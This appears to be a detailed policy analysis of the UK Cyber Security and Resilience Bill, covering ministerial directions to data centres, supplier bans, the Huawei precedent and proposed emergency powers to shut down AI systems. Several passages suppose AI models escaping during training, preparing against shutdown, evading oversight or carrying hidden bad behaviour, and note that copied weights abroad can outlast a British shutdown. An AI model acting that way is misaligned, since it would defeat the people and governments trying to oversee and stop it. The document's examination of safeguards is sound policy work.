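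The power is much weaker against a model that is dangerous but hasn't compromised a computer system. Suppose officials learned that a developer was training a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. If the data centre was secure and working properly, and no one had compromised a computer system, clause 43 would give the minister no basis for stopping the training. The minister could order better protection for the weights if there was a threat of theft, but the developer could still finish and release the model.

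Attacks on other organisations are a harder case. If a customer uses a model on rented chips to break into an electricity company, a minister could order that company to disconnect its compromised systems. But the August amendments require the compromised system to be one that the recipient of the direction uses or relies on. This may exclude the cloud provider, because its own machines are running as the customer instructed.

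The government could best argue that the attack is an "unauthorised … exploitation" of the cloud provider's system, because cloud contracts normally forbid customers from using the service to commit crimes. This is a reasonable reading, but the provider could reply that a customer who breaks a contract isn't an intruder. Most providers would close the account as soon as the government showed them the evidence. The legal gap would matter if the provider was slow, hostile or unconvinced. Some peers wanted a separate emergency power to shut down data centres and AI systems, which would have dealt with such cases more directly.

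### Handing over model weights

A direction can include "a requirement relating to the provision of information", and model weights are information. On a literal reading, a minister could order a company to hand them over. The data centre operator couldn't comply, but the cloud provider might be able to, and so could the developer if it was among those ministers can direct.

The literal reading conflicts with the purpose test, because the direction must reduce the risk from the compromise, and sending the government another copy of a model doesn't make the first copy safer. A minister would have a far better case for ordering the company to encrypt the weights, change who can access them or move them to machines the intruders haven't entered.

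The information power in clause 46, by contrast, is meant to help the minister use the Part 4 powers or decide whether to use them. The full weights would seldom be necessary for this either. If investigators found a suspicious file on a criminal's server, they could check whether it was the stolen model by comparing it with a digital fingerprint from the developer, a short string of characters calculated from the original file. If they needed to know how dangerous the model was, the developer could let the AI Security Institute test it without handing over a copy.

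There could be exceptions, for example if the developer had collapsed and nobody was left to secure the model. A minister might then argue that the safest place for it was a government computer. A court would still look closely at such an order, because clause 43 provides no compensation for the owner of the weights. The Human Rights Act protects companies' property, and taking property without any compensation is usually hard to justify under it.

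### Privacy and the role of judges

A direction could affect people who have never heard of the company that receives it. Under clause 43, a minister could, without anyone else's approval, order a cloud provider to record how certain customers use its machines and send those records to the government. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, normally need a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to intercept communications, which both a minister and a senior judge must approve.

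A direction probably couldn't replace such a warrant. Intercepting communications without lawful authority is a crime, and courts are unlikely to find that Parliament allowed it through general words about "information". But the line between a security log and surveillance isn't always clear. A list of failed logins helps catch intruders, while a list of every question that users put to an AI model would reveal a great deal about them. An express statement that directions can't replace a warrant would settle the matter, and the government would give up little by making it.

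The government's main response to concerns about the breadth of the power is that the clause requires any directed action to be necessary and proportionate. Its delegated powers memorandum, in UK Parliament's collection of papers on the Bill, describes this requirement as a safeguard. A court can enforce it, but the minister who wants the direction also applies the test, and a company may not know enough about the reasons for the direction to challenge it.

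Much of the outside scrutiny took place before August 2026, when the government proposed letting ministers extend the power to anyone who provides essential goods or services. According to UK Parliament's record of the Bill's papers, the campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International submitted joint evidence in February. The Lords Constitution Committee reported on 1 July and the Delegated Powers Committee on 21 July. All of them were considering a power over regulated companies.

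### How Parliament would find out

The government's policy statement of April 2025, as summarised in techUK's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, said that ministers would lay directions before Parliament unless this would create a national security risk. Laying a document means formally presenting it to both Houses, which makes it public. Clause 55 provides for this, but Parliament doesn't have to approve a direction before it takes effect.

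On 10 February, Spencer asked for confirmation that "somebody, or some mechanism of Parliament" would be able to examine the directions ministers withheld, even when national security required redactions. Narayan answered "Yes".

On 24 February, Spencer raised a point of order contrasting the minister's one-word answer with a letter the committee had since received (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026). The letter evidently didn't give Spencer the assurance that the answer had seemed to offer.

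One way to keep that promise would be to show secret directions to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of nine MPs and peers who can see classified material. The committee mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, and it has complained that security work in other departments falls outside its remit. The government could extend the remit to cover Part 4 without publishing anything.

The August amendments require an annual report on directions concerning suppliers, giving the number of directions and the kinds of services involved. They require no equivalent report on directions to operators under clause 43, so Parliament might not learn how many secret directions ministers had given to data centres in a year.

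Clause 40 requires a report to Parliament on the legislation at least once every five years, which must review any use of the powers in Part 4, including the power to give directions. Lord Clement-Jones proposed shortening the interval to three years, and Lord Arbuthnot to two, according to UK Parliament's September list of amendments. Clement-Jones also proposed removing a power that lets ministers change by regulations what the report must cover. If that power remains, a future government could ask Parliament to approve regulations dropping the review of Part 4 from the report.

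## Directions against particular suppliers

Clause 43 is poorly suited to concerns about an equipment manufacturer. For example, a data centre operator might plan to buy door controllers from a company that a hostile government could order to help its spies. The controllers might work perfectly for years without any attack, so a minister would struggle to point to a compromise. On 24 August 2026 the government proposed a separate power for such cases, the vendor-related direction, a ministerial order about a particular supplier's goods, services or facilities. Martin quotes the cyber security minister, Baroness Lloyd, as saying that the new powers "mean we can act before a threat materialises".

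The package contained 64 amendments, most of which only adjust the rest of the Bill to fit, according to DCMS's *Memorandum from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2026), which explains to a Lords committee why ministers want the powers. The new clauses, like the August changes to clause 43, have probably survived the later stages, but this is unconfirmed and details of the wording may have changed. Telecompaper's summary of the October amendments shows no sign of weaker provisions on suppliers.

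### The two conditions

Before giving a vendor-related direction, a minister must judge that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" because a company uses, or might use, another company's goods, services or facilities in connection with an important computer system. The minister must also judge that the direction is necessary because of that risk and that its requirements are proportionate to the direction's purpose.

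The risk condition is easy to meet, since it can apply before the buyer has bought anything and without any wrongdoing by the supplier. The government says it is concerned about suppliers with connections to hostile states, which it calls a "growing and serious" threat, as Woollacott reported. The wording covers more than those suppliers. NCC Group's *What the Cyber Security Resilience Bill means for organisations today*, a commentary by a security company, notes that risks could also come from defective design, so an honest manufacturer of badly written software could lose customers under the same power.

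The requirement that a direction be necessary and proportionate limits ministers more. If the danger comes from a manufacturer's remote connection to a cooling system, an order to cut the connection would deal with it, so an order to remove the chillers would be hard to defend.

The power covers suppliers established in Britain or abroad, wherever they provide their goods or services from, according to UK Parliament's list of the August amendments. A foreign manufacturer couldn't avoid it by selling through a British subsidiary. A direction can also concern equipment that the buyer uses outside the UK.

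### Who would receive the order

A direction against a supplier goes to the buyer. A minister who distrusts a maker of network switches would order the cloud provider to stop using that company's switches, and the order would place no duties on the manufacturer.

Before giving a buyer a vendor-related direction, ministers would have to name the buyer, or its type of company, in regulations that both Houses normally approve in advance. They could name companies that the NIS Regulations already cover, and others that carry on essential activities or provide essential goods or services. A data centre operator above the size threshold would have to be named, individually or by type, before it could receive such a direction, even though clause 43 applies to it automatically.

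DCMS argues that this power should cover some companies without giving them all the duties in the NIS Regulations. These companies already follow cyber security rules under another regime, but that regime doesn't let ministers give directions. Banks, which answer to financial regulators, might be an example.

A second set of regulations would fix how long the government has to decide a case. The clock could stop if, for instance, a company missed the deadline for answering a request for information. DCMS says ministers won't use the power until these time limits exist, so even after Royal Assent, the first vendor-related direction would have to wait for both sets of regulations.

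Ministers must normally consult the supplier as well as the buyer, with the same national security exception as in clause 43. Because of that exception, a supplier in the most sensitive cases might not learn of a direction until its customer stops ordering.

### What ministers could order and what the public would learn

A direction against a supplier can impose the same kinds of requirement as one under clause 43. The important ones are bans on buying or installing the supplier's products, restrictions on using them, and orders to modify, disable or remove those a company already has. The direction must identify the supplier and the products. As under clause 43, a ban could start at once, but an order to remove equipment must allow reasonable time.

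As soon as practicable afterwards, ministers must publish a notice identifying who received the direction and when it takes effect, and summarising its contents and the reasons for it. They can leave out anything whose publication would be contrary to national security or might harm a company's commercial interests "to an unreasonable degree". The required contents don't expressly include the supplier's name. As Martin points out, the public could learn that a data centre operator had received an order without learning whose products it had to stop using.

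This could be unfair to the operator, because its customers would know that something in the building worried the government but not what it was. It could also leave other buyers exposed, since a hospital with the same equipment would have no warning unless officials contacted it privately.

The annual report to Parliament would show the number of directions, the services involved, and how many directions ministers had changed or revoked. The August text has no national security exception for these figures, so the report would count even a direction whose notice revealed almost nothing. It would not have to give the cost of complying or the countries the suppliers came from.

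### The mandatory referral scheme

The government plans to start with a voluntary scheme. Companies that could receive vendor-related directions would use official guidance to decide whether a planned purchase looked risky and, if so, refer it to the government. The government would investigate and could then give a direction. DCMS judges that, on current intelligence, this scheme is enough, with the direction power as a backstop.

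The August amendments would also let ministers make regulations requiring companies to refer certain transactions. The regulations would define a "qualifying transaction", perhaps by its value, the type of purchase, its importance to an essential service or the identity of the supplier. For example, a cloud provider might have to refer any order for network equipment above £5 million, or an order of any value from a listed manufacturer. Ministers could apply the Bill's inspection powers and fines to companies that failed to refer a qualifying transaction.

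DCMS says the scheme would send purchases to the government "for clearance", which suggests that the buyer would wait for an answer, but the clause leaves the procedure to the regulations. Waiting matters a great deal for AI chips, because a company that misses its place in a manufacturer's queue may lose months. A sensible scheme would probably clear a supplier's standard products once and let later orders go ahead.

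Under the clause, ministers can make referral compulsory if they find the change "necessary or expedient". This is a lower threshold than "necessary and appropriate", the wording in one passage of the memorandum, because almost any useful measure is expedient. The procedure protects companies better, since ministers must consult and both Houses must approve the regulations first, even in urgent cases.

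A compulsory scheme would catch purchases that a careless or secretive buyer would never refer, but it would also produce a lot of paperwork about harmless ones. Starting with voluntary referrals seems right, because officials would learn which purchases cause concern before writing a legal definition.

### The Huawei precedent

Ministers have used a similar power once on a large scale. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets them designate a supplier as a security risk and then limit how telecoms companies use its equipment. In October 2022 they designated Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, and gave 35 telecoms companies a direction on using its equipment.

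The government had announced the policy in July 2020. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from many chips, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident in the security of products that Huawei would build with substitutes. The 2022 direction turned the policy into legal duties with these deadlines:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Install no new Huawei equipment in 5G networks |
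| 28 January 2023 | Remove Huawei equipment from sites significant to national security |
| 31 October 2023 | Keep Huawei's share of 5G and full-fibre access networks to 35% |
| 31 December 2023 | Remove Huawei equipment from the core, which routes traffic and manages the network |
| 31 December 2027 | Remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks |

Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible, told MPs in 2020 that the restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G rollout by two to three years in total. BT estimated its own share at about £500 million. The government extended the deadline for the core by 11 months to avoid disrupting networks, but BT reportedly still missed it for some older mobile services. The last deadline is a year away, so it is too early to say whether the programme will finish on time.

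Martin reports that the new power closely follows the telecoms one but gives the supplier weaker safeguards. Ministers would not have to designate the supplier publicly before acting against it, or send it a copy of the order. The new power would also require a published notice naming the buyer, which the telecoms law does not.

Huawei's case is evidence that ministers can force a major supplier out of British infrastructure if they allow enough time, but weaker evidence that they could do so quickly. Companies had almost seven and a half years between the announcement and the final deadline, and could buy 5G equipment from Ericsson or Nokia instead.

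AI chips often have a working life of only around five years, so a ban on new purchases would remove most of a supplier's chips from data centres in less time than telecoms companies were given to remove equipment. But ministers would have to direct far more companies than the 35 in telecoms, and each site combines equipment from dozens of suppliers. The suppliers hardest to replace are also mostly American, and ministers would be much slower to act against a company from a close ally.

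### Cooling controls, networks and management software

Cooling controls are a straightforward case. The operator of the site west of London uses them to run the building, and a supplier that could switch them off remotely could force every hall to shut down. The cheapest order would be to disconnect the supplier's remote access and have local engineers do the maintenance. If ministers wanted the controllers replaced, other manufacturers could supply them, though the operator might have to close the halls one at a time to install them.

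Some cooling units and generators contain a cellular module, a small device that connects a machine to the mobile phone network. Whoever controls the module can get into the machine without passing through the operator's network defences. Several MPs raised worries about Chinese modules in the Commons debate on 16 June, according to UK Parliament's transcript. One said that Norway and Denmark had discovered "kill switches" in hundreds of imported buses. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons technology committee, proposed a review of modules from companies that foreign states own or control. The minister, Narayan, later wrote to MPs about the threat, according to UK Parliament's list of papers on the Bill.

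A module's maker usually sells to the generator's manufacturer, and the data centre operator may not know who made the module. The August wording refers to goods "provided by another person" and doesn't require that person to supply the operator directly. A minister could therefore probably name either the generator's manufacturer or the module's maker in an order, though finding every affected machine would be harder.

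The cloud provider runs the site's network switches and remote management software. A hostile supplier of switches could copy unencrypted model weights as they passed between machines. Management software lets engineers restart servers and change their most basic settings remotely, so a malicious update could disable a whole hall. For either product, a minister could order the provider to block the supplier's access and test updates before installing them. Banning updates altogether would be risky because they also fix security flaws that other attackers might use.

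Several companies make network switches, but changing supplier can be difficult in an AI hall. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and manufacturers often design the chips, cables and switches to work as a set. An order to remove the switches could therefore force the provider to rebuild the hall.

### Chips, cloud services and AI models

A direction about AI chips would go to the cloud provider, since the data centre operator doesn't use its tenants' machines. As under clause 43, the provider could object that chips it rents out only for training aren't connected with any essential activity. Ministers who wanted to keep a distrusted company's chips out of Britain would do best to act before anyone had installed many of them, when a ban would cost little.

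To act against a foreign cloud service, a minister would issue the direction to the customer. The minister could order an electricity company to stop using a particular provider, or to keep its control systems off that provider's machines. To remove the provider from every essential service, the minister would have to direct each operator that uses it, and the provider could still serve everyone else.

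A supplier's services can also include AI models. If a water company used a foreign developer's model over the internet, a minister could order the company to stop without showing that anyone had compromised a system. This extends ministers' powers over AI, but only lets them control who uses a model. The developer could keep training it, even in a British data centre, and sell it to customers outside the specified groups.

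The position is less clear if the water company downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own machines. The developer might argue that it had published a file and provided nothing to the company. A minister would probably reply that publishing the file was a way of providing it. The risk would also be different, because the developer could not see the company's questions or switch the model off, although it could have trained the model to behave badly in particular circumstances.

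### What a ban would cost without a substitute

DCMS accepts that a direction could delay the purchase or replacement of a product and disrupt services. The disruption would be worst for AI chips, because few companies supply them, and developers write much of their software for one company's designs.

Suppose the cloud provider west of London has 40 racks of chips that cost £2.5 million per rack and should last five years. After two years, a minister orders it to remove them. With the cost spread evenly over those five years, the provider loses £60 million of its £100 million investment, less whatever it can get for the used chips. If replacements take nine months to arrive and the hall would have earned £3 million a month, it also loses £27 million in income. The August clauses provide no compensation for the buyer or the supplier.

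The developer renting the hall would have to find chips elsewhere, possibly abroad. If many British companies received the same order at once, they would compete for the same replacements and push up the price. A ban meant to reduce Britain's dependence on one foreign supplier could therefore increase its dependence on foreign data centres.

These costs affect the legal test as well as the politics. A minister who ordered immediate removal would need to explain why a ban on new purchases, tighter control of the supplier's access or a deadline several years away would not be enough. Even immediate removal could be proportionate if evidence showed that a manufacturer had built into its chips a way to steal model weights, but probably not if the concern were a more general one about the manufacturer's home country.

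### The digital sovereignty strategy

Ten weeks before the government proposed vendor-related directions, MPs debated whether Britain relies too heavily on foreign technology. New clause 13 would have required the government to publish a digital sovereignty strategy within a year, including plans to manage the risks of foreign interference and build up British suppliers, and a commitment to prioritise British technology in regulated companies' systems. MPs rejected the clause by 255 votes to 77, according to UK Parliament's voting record.

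The Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins argued that the Bill's other protections would mean little if Britain didn't know who controlled the underlying infrastructure. She said two American companies provided most of central government's cloud computing. Onwurah cited a Competition and Markets Authority estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together had 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, and warned that American law can require such companies to hand over data they hold in Britain. Asked how likely a foreign decision was to disrupt British plans, Onwurah would point to the US government's withdrawal of foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, an Anthropic AI model.

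Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026) described the concern as one of economics as well as national security. These two aims can conflict, because a British supplier may be less secure than a foreign one, or charge so much more that a hospital can afford less protection overall. During the debate, another MP asked what Britain could do about its reliance on Taiwanese chips. Collins replied that this was why the country needed a strategy, but no strategy would give Britain advanced chip factories within a few years.

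Onwurah's most persuasive point was that the government doesn't track how much its departments depend on Amazon and Microsoft, which the MP had found after seven years of written questions. Ministers can't judge whether a ban on a supplier is proportionate without knowing who uses its products and what else they could buy. A strategy that only collected these facts would be useful even to people who don't object to buying from American companies.

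Baroness Kidron and Baroness Ludford each proposed a new version in the Lords' Grand Committee, where the government could again block both versions. Ludford's softened the commitment to British technology by adding "where appropriate". Kidron's would have required a public dashboard measuring the concentration of infrastructure, exposure to foreign law and dependence on foreign states.

### The register of hostile states and the ownership review

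New clause 14 would have created a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's critical systems, to guide ministers in using Part 4. The register would have had to include any state that GCHQ had confirmed as a risk to even one essential service or critical supplier. MPs rejected the clause by 258 votes to 151.

A register of states would have told data centre operators which suppliers to treat with caution before they signed contracts, rather than leaving them to wait for a secret order. Onwurah pointed to a list kept by the US communications regulator, which determines what equipment companies can get approved for sale there. But that list covers particular equipment and services, which helps a buyer more than the name of a country. A register of states could also provoke retaliation, reveal what GCHQ knew and encourage buyers to assume that every unlisted country was safe. The government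 later chose case-by-case directions, which avoid these problems but don't tell buyers in advance which suppliers to treat with caution.

New clause 3, on foreign state ownership, didn't come to a vote. It would have given ministers six months to publish a review of how many regulated companies were wholly or partly owned by foreign states, whether those states could force the companies to help with spying, and whether the powers in Part 4 were adequate. The review would have counted a data centre operator in which a friendly country's investment fund held a small stake, but not a privately owned company that a hostile government could pressure informally.

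Vendor-related directions can partly address the risk where the suspect company runs the data centre, because "facilities" can include the building. A minister could order a cloud provider to move its machines out. The owner would keep the site and could let the vacated space to someone else, so ministers who objected to the ownership would have to use the National Security and Investment Act.

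## The proposed emergency power to shut down data centres and AI systems

The orders listed in clause 43 don't include closing a data centre or switching off an AI model, though a minister could sometimes do either under the clause's general wording. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who wanted an explicit power, told MPs on 2 June 2026 that most people would be surprised to find there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

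Sobel tabled new clause 12, which would have allowed "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres and AI systems in an emergency. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists 11 supporters: seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru MP and an independent. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled a longer version with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. This version added duties for AI providers, meaning companies that make AI systems available to many people in the UK or to essential services.

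Under both versions, ministers "may" create the power by regulations, so a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to. It would still have had to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency, including the development of "superintelligent AI". That wording only describes a subject for the reports and would not affect when a minister could shut something down, though ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that it could be the first legal definition of superintelligence.

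### What would count as an emergency

A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- There is a security or operational compromise of at least one relevant computer system.
- The use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if it has a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant damage to the country's defence, security or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

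The AI system doesn't have to act by itself, so an attack by a criminal gang directing a model would qualify. "Contributed to" is also easy to satisfy. If hackers used a chatbot to write an email that tricked an employee, and this let them disable a region's hospitals, the chatbot would have contributed to the attack. A minister could then argue for shutting it down, even though this wouldn't help the hospitals. Neither version requires a shutdown to be necessary or proportionate, or even to reduce the risk, although the regulations could add such tests and a court would probably expect some justification.

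Ministers could use the power only once a compromise exists, which makes it narrower than its supporters suggested. Sobel wanted ministers to be able to act on sufficient evidence that things would go wrong. Clement-Jones spoke of halting a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Under the text, a minister could act once an AI agent had got into an electricity company's network, even if it hadn't yet done any damage, but could not act on a warning that it might get in.

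Sobel also wanted the power to cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. The Commons version doesn't do this well, because it requires the AI system to be already available to the public or to essential services, which a model still in training is not. The Lords version also covers compromises caused by AI "operating from data centres", which could include a model that escapes during training. The minister would then have to close the data centre, because the power to shut down an AI system on its own covers only widely available systems.

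Like clause 43, neither version would cover a dangerous model that had nothing to do with the compromise of a computer system.

### Equipment, exercises and restarting

If ministers created the power, they would also have to make data centres that train or run AI prepare for its use. The Lords version extends these duties to AI providers. The regulations would have to cover:

- the technical equipment needed to carry out a shutdown
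- a secure channel for ministers' orders
- regular emergency exercises
- incident reporting and measures to prevent a repeat, before anyone restarts the systems.

Preparation matters because engineers design data centres to stay on. If someone cut the mains supply to the site west of London, batteries would take over and the generators would start. To close a single hall quickly, staff would need to know which circuits feed it and how to stop the machines without damaging other customers' data. An exercise would show whether this took minutes or hours, and whether the night shift could tell a real order from a hoax.

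Attackers could target the shutdown equipment. In the Commons debate on 16 June, MPs worried about kill switches hidden in imported Chinese equipment, according to UK Parliament's transcript. A remote switch connected to every large British data centre would give an attacker a similar way to shut them down. However, the amendment doesn't require remote control, so the regulations could leave the switches with staff on site.

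Ministers would also have to publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could help. For example, a council might ask about shutdown equipment before approving a new AI campus.

### The report to Parliament, offences and the High Court

Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report containing the order and the reasons for it, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The proposal makes no exception for national security. The reporting requirement would prevent a government from closing a data centre in secret, but it could also warn an attacker still active at another site. The government would have found it easier to accept a version that let the minister withhold operational details from the public and show them to the Intelligence and Security Committee.

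An operator that broke the rules on preparation or restarting would commit a criminal offence. Sobel's version didn't set a punishment. The Lords version, in UK Parliament's August list of amendments, sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine or both, and also covers AI providers. Neither version expressly makes it an offence to ignore a shutdown order. Ministers could probably fix this by writing a duty to obey orders into the regulations.

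The regulations could also let ministers, or someone they appointed, close premises and turn off systems themselves. They could do this only if they reasonably believed that someone was committing the offence, had committed it or might be about to. They would have to give the company written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable and tell it about its right to go to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel what ministers had required, add requirements of its own or order compensation.

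The High Court's special role covers only cases where ministers intervene in this way. A company that obeyed a shutdown order and later found that officials had made a mistake would have to rely on judicial review, where compensation is much harder to get. It seems unfair to give the company that cooperated the weaker remedy.

### Inspecting and approving models in advance

Clement-Jones also proposed giving the AI Security Institute, which currently depends on developers' cooperation, legal powers over "frontier" AI systems. Ministers would define which systems qualify by the computing power used in training, their capabilities or other criteria. The institute could set safety standards, inspect the systems and their developers' practices, and order a provider or operator to fix, restrict or suspend a system that failed to meet the standards.

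The institute could use these powers when a system's capabilities posed a "material risk" to the computer systems behind essential activities. It wouldn't have to wait for a compromise, so it could act earlier than a minister using the last-resort powers. But the condition applies to inspections as well as suspensions, so the institute would need evidence that a model was risky before it could inspect it, and a developer that refused to cooperate might hold most of that evidence. A better draft would have allowed inspection of any frontier system and kept the material risk test for suspension.

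Kidron's "red lines" clause, which Clement-Jones and Harding supported, would have gone further. Certain AI products would need the institute's approval before anyone made them available in the UK. They would have to demonstrate that they were not capable of, among other things:

- evading human oversight or resisting shutdown
- copying or improving themselves, or acquiring computing power, to an extent that put data at risk
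- carrying out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, or substantially accelerating them
- helping hostile states or others to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for attacks on critical infrastructure
- deceiving or manipulating populations at scale.

Kidron's explanatory note links the clause to an international call for AI red lines launched at the UN General Assembly and describes the limits as "not a ceiling but a floor". However, a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because a model that fails to break into a network may succeed later with better instructions.

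The clause on cyber attacks would also exclude useful models. Smith notes that researchers used OpenAI tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. A model that can find such flaws for defenders can also speed up an attack. Read literally, the clause would probably keep the most capable models out of Britain while attackers elsewhere kept using them.

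The clause applies only to AI products that count as relevant digital services, so it wouldn't cover a model still in training or one that a company uses only internally.

### What happened to the amendments

MPs debated new clause 12 on 16 June 2026 but didn't vote on it. They voted on three other amendments that day, according to a summary on the MP Valerie Vaz's website. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, accepted that the government must be equipped for fast-changing technology but argued that the Bill already gave it the means. He said a direction could require a company "to cease using and isolate an AI model" (Hansard, 2026). He encouraged Sobel to work with the government on other ways to reduce the risks. Sobel asked for a meeting, citing the complicated relationship between data centres, AI development and networks in Britain and abroad.

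The government took a similar position in the Lords. Introducing the Bill there on 14 July, the minister called its existing direction powers "essential last-resort levers", according to Westminster Brief. Sobel had used almost the same term for the proposed new powers.

The last-resort, AI Security Institute and red lines amendments were all tabled for the Lords' Grand Committee, where the government could block them and very probably did. Their supporters could have tried again at report stage on 26 October, when votes were possible, but it isn't clear whether they did. The Commons would have had to decide on the proposals on 24 November only if peers had added them to the Bill.

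Most likely, none of the three is in the current text. Telecompaper reported that the government tabled its own amendment on AI incidents a week before report stage. If the government had accepted a shutdown power, it would probably have announced it alongside that amendment.

### Comparison with clause 43

The table compares clause 43, including the government's August amendments, with the Lords version of the last-resort powers.

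| | Clause 43 | Last-resort powers |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Actual or threatened | Actual |
| Cause | Any | AI must have caused it or contributed |
| Whose system | One the company receiving the order uses or relies on | Any relevant system, including another company's |
| Level of risk | A risk to national security | A catastrophic risk |
| Limits on the order | Necessary, proportionate and aimed at reducing the risk | None stated |
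| What ministers can order | Any particular action, or a halt to one | Shutdown |
| Preparation | None required in advance | Equipment, secure channels and exercises |
| Parliament | Sees the order unless national security prevents it | Report within seven days |
| Penalties | Fines | Prison or fines for breaking the rules on preparation and restarting |
| Courts | Judicial review | Judicial review, with wider High Court powers if ministers step in themselves |

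The biggest advantage of the last-resort powers is that a minister could order a data centre to shut down even when the compromised system belongs to someone other than its operator. If a cloud provider's customer were using a model to attack an electricity company, clause 43 might not let the minister direct the provider. The last-resort powers would let the minister order the shutdown of the data centre where the attack came from, provided the risk was catastrophic.

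Clause 43 is more useful before an attack starts, because a threat is enough to justify using it. It also allows smaller steps, such as disconnecting ten racks from the internet.

### Whether ministers need a separate power

Narayan's argument is convincing when the company in danger is the one using the AI. If a water company's AI agent started changing chemical levels without permission, an order to isolate it would be the right response. Narayan's example doesn't cover an attack by a model in one company's data centre on another company. The simplest solution would be to amend clause 43 so that ministers could also direct whoever hosts the source of an attack.

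Sobel's case for preparation is stronger. A minister can't use clause 43 to make every AI data centre practise a shutdown when there is no particular threat. But Part 3 of the Bill would already give the government a general power to make regulations about the risks from compromises, and Sobel based new clause 12 on that power. Ministers could therefore probably require exercises and secure channels without a new emergency power, and they should. These preparations would be a small burden compared with the harm that could result if nobody knew how to switch off the right hall during an attack.

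Supporters also point to how bad the worst case could be. ControlAI quotes Sobel as telling *The Telegraph* that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". If this is even slightly likely, modest precautions are worthwhile. But this argument is weaker for the amendment, because a minister could use the power only after a computer system had been compromised. By then, an AI as capable as the one Sobel describes might already have prepared for a shutdown.

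### Hospitals, banks and investors

A shutdown could itself do serious harm. The minister introducing the Bill in the Lords argued for protecting data centres because they hold everything from NHS patient records to financial systems, which is also a reason to be careful about closing them. The data centre failures at Guy's and St Thomas' in the 2022 heatwave showed how seriously an outage can affect a hospital.

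Closing a shared building could therefore cause the large-scale disruption to essential services that the power is meant to prevent. If a hospital kept its records in the same building as the AI developer's chips, an order to close the building would take those records offline, but an order to disconnect only the developer's racks would not.

The "catastrophic risk" test would rule out closing a building over a minor incident, but it doesn't require the minister to choose the least damaging option. The regulations could require this, and could also make operators keep an up-to-date record of which circuits serve which customers. With those changes, harm to other customers would be a good reason to shut down less of a site rather than to reject the emergency power altogether.

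The effect on investment is harder to judge. Narayan told MPs that the government had designed its own powers with "the need for stability among regulated entities" in mind. Smith argues that regulation already delays British access to the best AI models, but was criticising the government's October amendment, not the shutdown power.

Investors would have reason to dislike the threat of prison and the cost of new equipment, but the government's own powers should worry them at least as much. Ministers can use those powers at a lower level of risk, sometimes in secret, and without paying compensation. Smith's objection applies much better to the red lines clause, which would require approval for every covered product before its release, whereas a shutdown power that ministers might never use wouldn't delay any releases.

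### When the model is also running elsewhere

Closing a data centre stops the computers inside it, but a model is a set of files that can be stored in many places at once. A model with two terabytes of weights takes less than half an hour to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Developers commonly run a popular model in several countries. If the British site closed, their software could redirect customers' requests to Ireland or the United States, and someone using the model for an attack might notice only a short delay.

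A training run is easier to interrupt because it needs thousands of chips working together, and the developer may not have that many free elsewhere. But developers regularly save their progress. If a saved copy is abroad, the developer can resume training once it finds enough chips. A British shutdown might delay the model by weeks or months but not prevent it.

The Lords version deals with this problem better than Sobel's because it covers AI providers. A developer can usually switch off all the copies it controls, wherever they are, whereas a data centre operator can only close its own building. The British government could put pressure on a foreign developer that had staff and customers in Britain, but would need another government's help if the developer refused. Even a willing developer couldn't switch off stolen weights, or open ones that thousands of people had already downloaded.

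Kelly reports criticism that a kill switch "only solves half the problem" and that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. Using more British technology would put more companies within reach of ministers' orders. It wouldn't help against an attack from a model running abroad, because the attacker doesn't need any British company's permission. Britain would instead have to block the attacker's connections, isolate the systems under attack and ask the country hosting the model to act.

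A British shutdown would work best in the first minutes of an incident, if the dangerous model was running at only one site and hadn't yet been copied. Speed would then matter more than the exact wording of the power, and staff who had practised a shutdown would have a much better chance of stopping the model.

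## Which acquisitions ministers can review

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review a foreign investor's purchase of a British data centre, even if the centre is well run and has no intruders in its network and no risky equipment. Ministers would have little reason to use the Bill's direction powers in such a case, because those powers depend on a threat to computer systems or a problem supplier.

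Ministers can review an acquisition only if there is a "trigger event", meaning that someone gains control of a company or an asset. The buyer's nationality doesn't matter at this stage. For AI compute, it is often hard to tell whether a deal gives anyone control as the Act defines it.

### Gaining control of a company

An investor gains control of a company, partnership or trust by acquiring a right or interest that has one of four results:

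- Its shareholding rises above 25%, above 50%, or to 75% or more.
- Its share of the votes passes one of the same steps.
- It gets enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company.
- It becomes able to influence the company's policy "materially".

Crossing each step is a separate trigger event. An investor that raises its stake in a data centre operator from 20% to 30% causes one trigger event, and causes another if it later goes from 45% to 55%. The increase from 30% to 45% in between doesn't normally count, because it crosses no step.

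Material influence has no fixed percentage threshold. An investor with 15% or less could have it, for example by also appointing a director whose technical advice the rest of the board usually followed.

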